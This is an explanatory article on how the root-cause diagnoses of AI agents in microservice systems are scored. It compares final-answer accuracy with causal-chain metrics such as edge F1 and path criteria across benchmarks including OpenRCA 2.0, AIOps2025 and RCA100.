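# Scoring the causal chain in an AI agent's diagnosis, not only the final answer

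## How a causal chain is scored

Root cause analysis traces a failure back to the fault that started it. In large software systems, on-call engineers do this by reading telemetry (the measurements, log messages and request records that a running system produces) to try to identify the broken part. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving this job to diagnostic agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps to find the cause of a failure or an illness. An agent sends a query, reads the result, forms a hypothesis and sends another query. It names a root cause after half a dozen rounds, or sometimes well over a hundred.

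The fault and the alarm are usually in different places. Much of the research concerns microservice systems, applications made up of many small programs that call one another over a network. In a web shop, for example, the frontend might call a checkout service, which calls an inventory service, which reads from a database. If the database's disk becomes slow, inventory waits for the database, checkout waits for inventory, and the frontend stops waiting and shows customers an error. The error at the frontend is the symptom, the slow database is the root cause, and the ordered steps between them form the causal chain: database → inventory → checkout → frontend. Each arrow means that a problem in one component caused a problem in the next. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) identifies this "multi-hop" spread, in which symptoms appear far from their causes,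 as a particular source of difficulty in cloud systems.

A fault can spread between services through shared hardware as well as through calls. For example, two services on the same machine can starve each other of memory without exchanging a message. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew up correct chains for 500 incidents and allowed both kinds of link.

An outcome metric scores only the agent's final answer. A process metric scores how the agent reached that answer, which can include the causal chain.

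### Scoring the final answer

The simplest outcome metric is exact match, which compares the component the agent names with a label. The share of incidents with a match is the top-1 accuracy, often written Acc@1. Older methods return a ranked list of possible causes, so the field also uses top-k accuracy, which counts an incident as solved if the true cause is among the first k names. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the true cause, so an incident whose true cause is ranked second scores 0.5.

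Top-k accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of k. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran BARO, a statistical method, on 90 incidents from a demonstration web shop. Its top-1 accuracy was 0.14 and its top-3 accuracy was 0.93. BARO would therefore be useful to an engineer with time to check three suspects, but an automatic repair script that acts on the first would usually restart the wrong service.

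Exact matching also needs a rule for what counts as the same name. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) matches strings strictly, so "emailservice" (the whole service) and "emailservice-0" (one running copy of it) are different answers. This distinction matters because the repairs differ. However, *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents inside live failing systems, reports that predefined labels are often ambiguous and overlap, and that agents with correct diagnoses often lost the point because of their wording. It instead uses a language model with a checklist to make the comparison, which has its own problems.

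A more serious problem with outcome metrics is that a method can get credit for the right answer without diagnosing anything. Fang and colleagues showed this with a deliberately simple program, SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a measurement leaves its usual range, when a service becomes several times slower than normal, or when words like ERROR pile up in the logs. Then it blames the service with the most alerts. It does not model causes or output a causal chain. On one set of 30 incidents it named the right service first in 83% of cases, against 50% for BARO. On another it reached 93%, against 87% for the method published with the data. It lost on others, by 81% to 99% in one case, but across four widely used public benchmarks it often matched or beat much more elaborate methods. It did well because the broken service also had the most conspicuous symptoms in most of those incidents. When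 the researchers built a harder set of 1,430 incidents, eleven published methods averaged a top-1 accuracy of 21%, and the best reached 37%.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Researchers on mathematical reasoning had already encountered correct answers backed by faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a language model on grade-school math problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final number, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps, either through human solutions to imitate or through human labels on the model's own steps. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong result, separately from trace error, the share with at least one wrong step among problems with a correct result.

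A model trained only on whether its answers were correct got 23.5% of final answers wrong, almost the same as the 22.3% for a model trained on human solutions. Among the correct answers, however, the trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the other. These exact figures are not very reliable because the human raters often disagreed. Depending on how disagreements are treated, the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%. The best system in the study had a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

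Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the approach at OpenAI. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a model to predict the marks. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution among many candidates solved 78.2% of a test set of competition problems. On recent school and competition exams, the same model picked a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers alone. Lightman and colleagues used the steps to choose a solution but still judged success by the final answer, so the trace error of Uesato and colleagues is closer to a process metric in the sense used here.

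Correct answers reached through faulty steps are still a problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a way to train step-scoring models from final-answer labels alone, which requires treating these solutions as noise in the labels. The researchers tested how well the method tolerates this noise by deliberately planting such solutions among 5% to 20% of the correct ones.

In root cause analysis an early attempt came from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *mABC*, which describes seven language-model agents that vote on one another's answers. The researchers scored the root causes and the paths separately:

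Root cause accuracy = (correct causes − 0.1 × wrong causes) ÷ all true causes

Path accuracy = (correct paths − 0.2 × wrong paths) ÷ all true paths

The penalties are small because the researchers consider an extra cause less harmful than a missing one. They doubled the penalty for paths to put more weight on precision. With GPT-4-Turbo, the system scored 54.4 on causes and 48.2 on paths for a simulated train-ticket application, and 45.5 and 39.3 on a second dataset, so even here paths were harder to get right than causes. But path accuracy counts whole paths. If a path must match in full, an agent that leaves out one of four services gets the same penalty as one that invents the whole path, and an agent whose paths are all wrong scores below zero.

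Anyone who knows algebra can check a step in an algebra problem, but checking a claim about an event, such as "Inventory slowed down because the database did," requires a record of what happened. Scoring a diagnosis therefore needs a reference chain, the chain that a benchmark treats as correct.

### What the agent states, inspects and writes

Papers in this literature use "reasoning path" to mean at least three different things, and a single paper can mix them. In *mABC*, "path accuracy" concerns the fault's route through the services, while "average path length" is the number of steps the agents took to finish.

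Lu and colleagues record each run of an agent as a series of rounds, each with a thought, an action (usually a database query on the telemetry) and a result. After the run, they prompt the agent to name a root cause and draw a graph of how the fault spread. That graph is the *stated chain*. The actions and results show the *inspected evidence*. The thoughts and any justification in the final answer are the *written reasoning*. The agent's trajectory is the whole record of tool calls and results, including the thoughts if they were kept.

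A metric for one of these objects does not measure the others. Suppose an agent inspects only the frontend and checkout, but correctly states the full chain back to the database by relying on what it learned in training about typical web shops. If the reference asks for one measurement from each of the four services, the agent's evidence coverage (the share of the reference evidence it inspected) is 0.5. Another agent might inspect all four services and then misread what it finds, which gives full coverage but a wrong chain. A third might write "the database looks healthy" in round five and blame the database in round nine without explaining the change. Neither the chain score nor the evidence score would measure that inconsistency.

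Unsupported links are common in wrong diagnoses. Lu and colleagues note that the links in an agent's final graph "need not be query-verified". They examined 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai, a general-purpose research agent, to find what went wrong in each. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, 54.0% of the wrong diagnoses asserted a link between two services that the agent had never tested in the request records. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, the share was 68.3%. These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not give the rate for agents in general.

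Some benchmarks assess the causal path separately from the agent's reasoning. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark on data pipeline faults, has one axis for how much of the path the agent covered and another for how much of the reference reasoning it recalled. Riddell and colleagues ask for a component, a fault type, a path and a written justification in every hypothesis, and examine the step-by-step trace separately from all four.

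### Node F1 and edge F1

The usual approach is to treat the agent's stated chain as a graph, with components as nodes and cause-to-effect arrows as edges, and compare it with the reference. Precision is the share of what the agent stated that is in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the agent stated. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. For example, an agent that listed all 50 services of an application would have perfect recall on a four-service chain but a precision of 0.08. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.54, while the F1 is 0.15.

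Write V and E for the nodes and edges the agent stated, and V₀ and E₀ for those of the reference. The definitions that Lu and colleagues use are then:

Node F1 = 2 |V ∩ V₀| ÷ (|V| + |V₀|)

Edge F1 = 2 |E ∩ E₀| ÷ (|E| + |E₀|)

F1 is twice the number of shared items, divided by the number the agent stated plus the number in the reference. Edge F1 takes direction into account, so database → inventory and inventory → database are different edges. It is undefined when the fault and the symptom are in the same component, because there are no edges to compare. For one later experiment, Lu and colleagues kept only the 57 of a benchmark's 103 incidents whose path had at least one edge and whose edges all appeared in the telemetry.

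Two related metrics are also used. Exact chain match is stricter and gives a point only if the agent's stated graph is identical to the reference. Reachability is looser and measures whether the agent's arrows form a path from the cause it named to the symptom.

In the web shop example, the reference has four nodes and three edges. Below are four wrong chains an agent might state, none of which counts as an exact chain match.

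| Prediction | Stated chain | Root cause right? | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Named cause reaches the symptom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Skips inventory | database → checkout → frontend | Yes | 0.86 | 0.40 | Yes |
| (b) Reverses every arrow | frontend → checkout → inventory → database | Yes, if the agent names the database separately | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| (c) Goes through payments | database → payments → checkout → frontend | Yes | 0.75 | 0.33 | Yes |
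| (d) Starts at inventory | inventory → checkout → frontend | No | 0.86 | 0.80 | Yes |

The chain that skips inventory has three nodes, all in the reference, so its node F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.86. Only one of its two edges, checkout → frontend, is in the reference, so its edge F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.40. The chain that detours through payments replaces one of the four nodes, which gives a node F1 of 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75. That replacement makes two of the three edges wrong, so the edge F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.33.

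The reversed chain comes from an ordinary mistake. The frontend calls checkout, checkout calls inventory, and inventory calls the database, so the arrows in a call diagram run from frontend to database. In this incident, the fault travels the other way. An agent that copies the call diagram names every node correctly but reverses every edge. Lu and colleagues have a failure code for cases where the agent misreads which side of a call a measurement belongs to and reverses the fault's direction. The code applied to 86.0% of the wrong diagnoses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61.5% of those with Qwen. Reversing the call diagram would not be a safe fix, because faults also spread through shared machines.

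Whether the reversed chain has the right root cause depends on how the scorer identifies the agent's answer. If the agent names the database in a separate field, it gets full marks on the outcome metric. If the scorer takes the root cause to be the node with no incoming arrow, the answer becomes "frontend" and is wrong. *EvoCause* (2026), a method for tracing cascades of alarms, uses this second rule to identify root causes in its graphs.

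The prediction that starts at inventory has by far the highest edge F1 of the four, but it is the only one that omits the database, which is the actual root cause. An engineer who followed it would restart the inventory service while the disk kept failing. An engineer who followed the chain that skips inventory would fix the right machine, with a gap in the explanation. Ranking agents by edge F1 alone would put the first prediction above the second, and ranking them by root cause alone would give the detour through payments the same score as a perfect diagnosis. Evaluations therefore need to report both chain F1 and the outcome score, and to keep them separate, because a combined number would not show whether an agent got the root cause or the chain wrong.

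Real agents can name the right root cause without getting the whole causal chain right. Lu and colleagues ran nine agent systems on 500 incidents using Qwen, and ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, again using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the incidents where an agent named the right root cause, the average edge F1 never exceeded 0.67. Switching to Sonnet raised ThinkDepth.ai's top-1 accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but its edge F1 on correctly solved incidents only rose from 0.66 to 0.67. OpsAgent solved 45.8% of incidents and AIQ solved 77.6%, yet both had an edge F1 of 0.61 on the incidents they solved. The two measures are still related, since every system had a lower edge F1 on the incidents it got wrong. Both models date from early 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do at the end of the year.

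Edge F1 was below node F1 in all ten of these configurations, and Lu and colleagues conclude that working out how a fault spread is harder than identifying which services it touched. That is probably true, but some of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. As the payments example shows, one wrong node in the middle of a chain makes two edges wrong. A fairer test would count the edges the agent missed in incidents where it got all the nodes right.

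Exact chain match, like path accuracy in *mABC*, gives a near miss the same score as a fabrication. Reachability is too lenient. The detour through payments passes because its arrows lead from the database to the frontend. The chain that starts at inventory also passes, because the test doesn't check whether the named cause is right. Reachability becomes a demanding test only when the scorer also requires the correct cause and a path that the fault really took. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both.

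Reporting several of these measures together takes little extra work. *EvoCause* reports four on synthetic data: node F1, exact match per case, graph F1 and a scaled count of the edits that separate two graphs. Refining the graph with a language model raised the first three by 11.59, 9.40 and 4.59 percentage points, so the apparent size of the improvement depends on which measure is reported.

### Indirect links and averages

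The link database → checkout is arguably correct, since the slow database did cause the trouble at checkout, by way of inventory. A scorer might reasonably credit an indirect link whenever the reference contains a directed route from the link's start to its end. There are several ways to do this, and the chain that skips inventory gets quite different scores depending on which is used.

If indirect links count towards precision only, both of the agent's links are acceptable and precision rises from 0.50 to 1. Recall stays at one of three reference links, so the F1 is 0.50. If the scorer instead lists every pair of components in which one affected the other, directly or indirectly, the reference has six pairs and the agent's chain has three, all correct, for an F1 of 0.67. If the link database → checkout also counts as covering both of the reference links it skips, recall and the F1 both rise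 to 1.00. This last version is too lenient for most purposes, since an agent could state only database → frontend and still score 1.00.

The version with pairs also lowers the score of the chain that starts at inventory from 0.80 to 0.67, which removes the large advantage it had despite having the wrong root cause. The reversed chain scores zero under all three rules. A published edge F1 is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

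Papers also differ in how they combine incidents. Some average the F1 scores of individual incidents, while others pool the edges of all incidents and compute a single F1. Suppose one incident has a single edge, and the agent states only that edge. Another has nine edges, and the agent states nine, three of them correct. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67. Pooling gives four correct edges, with ten stated and ten in the reference, for an F1 of 0.40. Pooling usually gives the lower figure because it gives more weight to long chains, which are also harder. Both methods are valid, but averaging weights every incident equally, so it fits better if the goal is to measure how often an engineer gets a usable explanation.

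Lu and colleagues average over incidents. *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark for troubleshooting telephone networks, does too, but it scores fault locations and cause labels by intersection over union, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items that appear in either set. Intersection over union is always lower than F1 unless both are 0 or 1. The nodes of the payments chain would get 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 instead of 0.75, so comparing the two scores across papers would be a mistake.

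Pooling results from different systems can mislead in a similar way. Root cause benchmarks commonly rank methods by a single top-1 accuracy over several subsystems. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) objects that the method that wins overall may not be the best one on the system an engineer runs.

### Where the reference chain comes from

Engineers often never settle what caused what in a real outage. Benchmarks therefore mostly use fault injection, deliberately breaking a test system so that the true cause is known. A tool fills a disk, delays network packets or makes a function throw errors at a recorded time, and the telemetry from that period becomes a test case.

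An injected fault does not always cause a visible failure. Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into TrainTicket, an open-source ticketing application with about 50 services, and only 1,430, roughly one in six, became validated cases. Many of the rest had no effect that users would have noticed. Of the 31 types of fault the researchers designed, 25 consistently did visible damage. Cai and colleagues lost cases for other reasons too. Sometimes retries or automatic scaling compensated for the fault. In other cases an alert fired, but the traces were too faint for even an expert to reconstruct a chain. The system also sometimes failed in an unintended way, as when pressure on the processor led the machine to kill a program for lack of memory, so the label no longer described the event.

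An injection record also gives only the first node of the chain. To get the rest, Lu and colleagues compared telemetry from before and after each injection, consulted the map of which service calls which, and drew the path by hand with some help from algorithms. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each of the 500 graphs and agreed on 97.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.59. It was this much lower because each reviewer accepted nearly 97% of the graphs, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. *SREGym* describes this kind of annotation as too laborious and error-prone to scale, and gives that as a reason for scoring diagnoses without it.

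Cai and colleagues concede that expert labellers may omit valid routes from the reference, and that an agent which reaches the right cause by an unlabelled route then gets less credit than it deserves. In the web shop, suppose the fault also travelled through payments, which reads from the database and slowed checkout down too. The full reference would then have five edges, and the chain through payments would have three of them right. Its edge F1 should be 0.75, and the 0.33 in the table would be too low because the labellers missed a route. The original chain through inventory, which had a perfect score, would also get 0.75.

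## OpenRCA 2.0: chains rebuilt from injected faults

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that several later studies reuse, originally had no reference chains. It contains 335 failures from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of telemetry. Each question gives a half-hour window, states how many failures occurred in it and asks for one or more of the fault's start time, the component where it began and its reason, such as high memory usage. An answer earns one point if every requested element matches the label, with a minute's leeway on the time, and zero otherwise.

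The best performer at publication was Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside an agent that wrote Python code to search the telemetry. It solved 11.3% of the questions: 16.8% of those asking for one element, 9.1% of those asking for two, and none of those asking for all three. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran the same agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, and their results for the separate systems work out at about 22% overall. Others have used the benchmark to study mistakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), for example, sorted the failures from 1,675 runs into 12 types.

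An agent can get credit for a partly wrong diagnosis when the question covers only one element of it. Xu and colleagues describe an example from the bank data, where the agent had to name only the component. The agent followed the calls between servers, noticed that one named Tomcat01 kept calling itself, and concluded that Tomcat01 was losing network packets. The label also names Tomcat01, but gives network latency as the reason. The scorer awarded the point because it checked only the component. It also could not check how the problem spread from Tomcat01 to the rest of the bank's system, because the labels don't record that path.

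### Can the telemetry support the labels?

Xu and colleagues took their data from a series of public competitions and knew that some of the labels were bad. They hired three engineers to check 412 records and kept 335. For each record, the engineers looked up the component named in the label, plotted the measurements relevant to the labelled reason, and checked whether something abnormal began at the labelled time. The engineers disagreed on 8 records.

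That procedure establishes that the labelled fault left a mark. It doesn't establish that someone without the label could have picked out that mark from all the others, because the engineers did not check the telemetry of other components. A critique by a company that sells incident-investigation software, Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, gives three examples from the bank data where this seems to matter:

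- The label blames high memory usage on a database server, but memory usage was about 98% before, during and after the fault.
- The label blames a full disk on a web server. Thirteen components had anomalies in that window, and many had more than the labelled one.
- The label blames processor load on one of two servers with nearly identical readings, and the labelled server's response time improved during the incident.

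Xu and colleagues had anticipated something like the memory case. If a memory fault in the bank system did not show clearly in the memory readings, their engineers could accept response times and service logs as evidence instead, which may be why the record was kept. But many faults slow a server down, so an agent that found the slowdown would still have little reason to answer "memory".

Traversal has a commercial interest in the argument, and three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Gopal and Krishnan come closer to estimating one. They gave a language-model agent the correct answer to each of 70 incidents from the online market and had it search for supporting evidence. The agent found no evidence for the labelled reason in 8 incidents, and none for the labelled component in only one. Two practising engineers checked a sample of these judgements and mostly agreed with them.

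The count of eight could be too low, because an agent that knows the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would never have singled out. It could also be too high, because the agent relied partly on an extract of readings that had crossed a threshold, and in at least one case the problem was the threshold rather than the telemetry. A cleaner test would give engineers the telemetry without the labels and measure how often they reach the same answer. Until someone does that, low scores on OpenRCA partly reflect flaws in the labels, more so for reasons than for components.

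Xu and colleagues present the incidents in this part of the data as real-world failures, but Gopal and Krishnan treat the labels as records of injected faults. Gopal and Krishnan also found that the median gap between injections was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the 30-minute window in each question. Readings at the start of a window are therefore often still abnormal from the previous fault, and an agent that reasonably looks for the earliest anomaly can diagnose the wrong incident.

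### Faults that travel

Even with perfect labels, a chain metric needs incidents in which the fault spreads, and these were scarce in the older public datasets. The same research group had shown that SimpleRCA, its alert-counting program, often matched published methods on those datasets. To find out why, Fang and colleagues sorted 737 incidents from eleven of the datasets by where strong symptoms appeared. A symptom counted as strong if, for example, a reading reached twice its normal level. In 68% of the incidents, only the deliberately broken service had strong symptoms. In 18%, no service did. In the other 14%, another service looked worse than the one at fault.

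Incidents in the 68% are easy to localise and have almost no chain to reconstruct. For those in the 18%, the telemetry may contain too little evidence for any method to use. Only incidents in the last group resemble the one in the web shop with the slow database, where the alarm goes off several services away from the disk.

The group's harder set of 1,430 incidents also addressed the crowding. For each run, the researchers warmed up the ticketing application for four minutes, recorded four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with the fault, and then redeployed the whole application before the next injection. They kept only runs in which users would have noticed the fault because requests failed significantly more often or took much longer.

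The published methods averaged only 21% top-1 accuracy on this set, which Fang and colleagues attribute only partly to long chains. Some methods failed because an important service produced too little telemetry, and others because they assumed that the request rate stays steady during an incident. Some took hours to run. The researchers also concede that their 25 fault types may not occur in the same proportions in production, so the low average shows that the set is hard, but not how the methods would perform at a real company.

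The labels in this set come from the injection settings, so they show only where each fault started. The check on users' requests showed where it ended up, but the route between the two was still missing.

### Working forward from a known fault

OpenRCA 2.0, which Fang and colleagues published in June 2026, adds the causal chain. Its labelling protocol, PAVE, is built around forward verification, in which the researchers start from the fault they injected and reason towards its effects instead of guessing at causes from the symptom.

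Working backwards from symptoms to a cause is harder than working forwards from a known cause. Suppose the frontend of the web shop is returning errors, and checkout, payments and inventory are all slow. An investigator working backwards has three possible causes, and because the services slowed down together, the timing doesn't show which one affected which. The cause may also be a component nobody has thought to check.

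Now suppose the investigator is the person who slowed the database's disk at 14:02. Working forward would go roughly like this:

1. Start at the database. Its slowdown needs no explanation, because the experimenter caused it. In particular, inventory can't have caused it.
2. List the components that the fault could reach directly: services that call the database, and services that share its machine.
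3. Compare each one's telemetry from before and after 14:02. If inventory became slow and another service on the list did not, keep the link to inventory and drop the other.
4. Repeat from inventory, then from checkout, until the route arrives at the errors on the frontend.

In a procedure like this, a link needs both a channel through which the fault could have travelled and a sign that it did. Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the OpenRCA 2.0 team, required both for the graphs they drew by hand. Every link needed a service call or a shared resource, plus abnormal request records, shifted measurements or log entries from the period of the fault. PAVE's exact test for a link may differ, but the need for both follows from its method.

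The injection gives much stronger evidence for the start of the chain than for the rest. The experimenter intervened only on the database, so the downstream effects were caused by that intervention. But nobody intervened on inventory. If checkout calls inventory and both read from the database, both will slow down at 14:02. The link inventory → checkout then has a channel and a sign, even if checkout would have slowed down just as much without it. To test that link, the experimenter would have to repeat the injection with calls between the two services replaced by instant dummy responses. A verified chain is therefore well supported, but an agent that disagrees with one of its middle links could still be right.

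According to the dataset card *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), the researchers assembled 500 incidents in May, the month before the paper. They pooled older runs of the ticketing application with newer runs from three applications. For each run, a program generated a graph of affected services, following the fault for up to 15 hops. The researchers discarded runs that had no graph, an empty graph, a graph containing a loop, or a fault in the frontend. They chose the 500 from the remaining 705, limiting how many could share an application, a type of fault or a root cause.

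Each of these filters makes scoring easier but the incidents somewhat less realistic. Without loops, every chain has a clear start and end, but real outages do contain loops. For example, a slow database can make callers retry, which adds load and slows the database further. The dataset is also less varied than its three applications suggest, because 314 of the 500 incidents come from the ticketing application, 132 from a hotel-booking application and only 54 from a demonstration web shop.

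### Three pass marks for the same answers

The paper reports average results for 11 models on 500 incidents under three criteria. For each criterion, the last column of the table shows an answer to the web shop incident that would barely pass.

| Criterion | Average share of incidents | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set of root causes | 20.7% | "Database" and nothing else |
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% | "Database, payments and cart" |
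| A correct service, tied to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% | The same three names, plus database → inventory → checkout → frontend |

The drop from 76.0% to 20.7% comes from a stricter criterion for the final answer, not from scoring the chains. Some incidents have two injected faults, and an agent that finds only one of them passes the looser criterion but fails the stricter one. The same happens when an agent names the right service along with a wrong one. An engineer would mind this second mistake less if the list of named services were short, but the looser criterion as stated doesn't limit its length. These models would look nearly useless if a benchmark reported only the 20.7%, and nearly ready for deployment if it reported only the 76.0%.

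The looser figure is more comparable to most other results in this field. Lu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the one service it names is among the true causes, and the strongest agents in their study scored close to 80% with Qwen. Their 500 incidents are a different sample and all come from the ticketing application, so the similarity between the two figures is only a rough check.

The drop from 76.0% to 61.5% is the one that matters for process metrics. In 14.5% of all incidents, the average model named a correct service but did not connect it to the symptom by a verified path. Fang and colleagues call this an ungrounded diagnosis. If every grounded answer is also among the partly correct ones, as their description implies, the share of partly correct answers without support is:

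(76.0 − 61.5) ÷ 76.0 = 0.19

For a typical model, that means about 380 partly correct answers across 500 incidents, of which just over 70 are unsupported. The 19% is pooled across all 11 models, so individual models could be well above or below it.

Some of those 70 or so answers will be guesses. A service with conspicuous symptoms is often the right one to blame, as SimpleRCA showed, and an agent can blame it without knowing how it affected anything else. In other cases, the agent may have understood the incident but reversed a causal link, or given a valid route that the reference lacks. The 19% therefore estimates how often the stated chain fails to support the answer, and probably overestimates how often the agent was lucky. *DataTrace*, which found lucky guesses by agents working on data pipelines, notes that another study found the same in agents that write software and called it a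 "Lucky Pass".

The path criterion can also err in the opposite direction because it applies to what the agent states. Some of the 61.5% could come from agents that filled in the route without inspecting the services on it, which only their trajectories would show.

Lu and colleagues say that the gap between 76.0% and 61.5% mirrors their own gap between node F1 and edge F1, but the resemblance is loose. An agent could pass the path criterion on every incident and still have a mediocre edge F1, because the path criterion requires only one valid route from cause to symptom, while edge F1 falls with every missing or invented link.

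### The released scorer and its short chains

The researchers have also released a second collection, described in the dataset card *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (OperationsPAI, 2026). Despite its name, it is the larger of the two, with 635 incidents from five applications, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. For each incident, its evaluation reports whether the answer is correct, an F1 score for the causal graph, and path reachability. The card gives no formulas and does not specify whether the graph F1 counts services, links or both. The examples in the previous section show how much that choice can change a score.

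Service names could also affect the score. In the one incident shown on the card, the researchers overloaded the processor of the search service in a hotel-booking application. The listed route runs through "hotel-reserv-search", "search", "frontend" and "search" again, which are probably only two services, one of them under two names. A scorer that compared the strings directly would penalise an agent for writing search → frontend, even though that is a fair summary of the incident.

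For the 500-incident set, anyone can download the graph of affected services for each incident and compute an overlap score. According to the dataset card, the researchers deliberately left out the file containing the results of the program's reasoning, though the Lite set includes it. An outside researcher who doubts a link in one of the 500 graphs can therefore check it only against the raw telemetry.

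Most of the chains are short. According to the card for the 500 incidents, the median number of services on a graph's longest route is three, with a lower quartile of two, an upper quartile of four and a maximum of nine. At least half of the incidents therefore have no route longer than two links, and at least a quarter have none longer than one.

Edge F1 is hard to interpret when the correct graph has only one link. An agent that states one link scores either 1 or 0. If it states the right link and adds a wrong one, it scores 0.67, and with two wrong ones it scores 0.50. An average edge F1 of 0.60 over such incidents could come from an agent that is perfect on 60% of them and scores zero on the rest, or from one that nearly always finds the right link but adds wrong ones. The average does not distinguish these agents, even though they need different fixes.

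Short chains also make the path criterion easier to pass. If the agent correctly blames the search service for an alarm at the frontend, the only possible two-service chain is search → frontend, and stating it takes no further understanding of the incident. Incidents like this may account for much of the 61.5%. If so, the share of unsupported answers on longer chains would be well above 19%.

The first incident listed on the card for the 500 has a different problem. The researchers broke two services of the hotel-booking application, "geo" and "profile", at once. The reference graph contains only these two services and one link between them. Both services had alarms, and each one's injected fault is enough to explain its symptoms. An agent that reported two separate faults and no link would get a perfect root-cause set and a perfect node F1, but an edge F1 of zero.

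Breaking down the scores by chain length would help with most of this. Lu and colleagues do so for top-1 accuracy, measuring length by the shortest route from the cause to the service with the alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 89.5% on the shortest chains to 57.1% on the longest when run with Qwen. ThinkDepth.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%. The group with the longest chains probably has only about 21 incidents, since all of its scores are multiples of one twenty-first. Still, a stronger model seems to remove much of the difficulty that long chains add to finding the cause. The same breakdown for the path criterion would show whether a stronger model also helps agents explain how the fault spread.

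## AIOps2025 and RCA100: process points in two public competitions

OpenRCA 2.0 applies separate criteria to an agent's answer and to the path behind it. A competition needs a single score to rank its teams, and in 2025 the organisers of two Chinese competitions included both the answer and the reasoning in that score. Cai and colleagues describe the datasets and scoring rules. AIOps2025 has 400 injected faults and was built for a China Computer Federation contest that attracted 561 teams. RCA100 has 103 faults and was built for an Alibaba Cloud contest that attracted 5,532 teams.

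Both datasets come from demonstration web shops of about a dozen services. In AIOps2025, the agent gets only a time window and a one-sentence notice that something went wrong in it, so it has to find the symptom as well as the cause. In RCA100, by contrast, every case includes a map of how the components are connected, and 90 of the 103 cases also include the name of the component that raised the alert.

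### Labels for evidence

Both datasets used the same labelling process. Detection software flagged unusual readings, log entries and request records. Three site reliability engineers then independently confirmed or revised these candidates, and a senior engineer settled the remaining disagreements. Cai and colleagues don't report how often the three engineers disagreed. That figure would have helped show how much of the evidence list depends on individual judgement.

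The organisers also repeated each injection several times before accepting it. They wanted the labels to record what an expert should see in the telemetry, which can differ from what the injection command did. The 503 accepted cases come from a much larger pool, because many injections don't yield a usable case for the reasons given earlier.

This selection makes process scoring possible, because every remaining case has evidence that someone traced. It also means that an agent never faces an incident where the right answer is that the telemetry is inconclusive. The faults are also simpler than real ones. Cai and colleagues point out that an injected fault usually has one cause and controlled settings, while production failures often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time.

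AIOps2025 stores the evidence for each case as a flat list. RCA100 attaches it to the steps of a causal chain, which takes more work to label but records what each piece of evidence is supposed to support.

### AIOps2025: evidence as keywords

An answer in AIOps2025 consists of a component, a short reason, and a reasoning trace, which is a numbered list of steps with an action and an observation in each. The score is:

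Score = 100 × (0.4 × location accuracy + 0.4 × type accuracy + 0.1 × explainability + 0.1 × efficiency)

Location accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names exactly the right component. For a network fault between two services, naming either service counts. Type accuracy depends on the reason the agent gives for the fault. Each case has a list of accepted phrases, and any one of them earns full credit. If none appears, the scorer uses embedding similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

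The other two terms are the process metrics. Explainability is the share of the expected evidence points that turn up somewhere in the agent's observations, by strict matching of measurement names, log keywords or component names. Efficiency depends on L, the average number of steps in the agent's traces:

Efficiency = min(1, exp(−(L − 5) ÷ 5))

An average of five steps or fewer gives 1. Six steps give 0.82, ten give 0.37 and fifteen give 0.14.

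In one published case, the organisers overloaded the processor of the shop's email service. The expected evidence is the service's processor usage, response time and number of running processes. If this case were the whole dataset, an agent that named "emailservice", gave "CPU saturation" as the reason and mentioned two of the three measurements in a five-step trace would score 40 + 40 + 6.7 + 10 = 96.7. An agent with the same answer that mentioned all three measurements but took ten steps would score 93.7, and one that mentioned none in five steps would score 90. An agent would lose 40 points for naming a single running copy, "emailservice-0", instead of the service, four times as many as for leaving out all the evidence.

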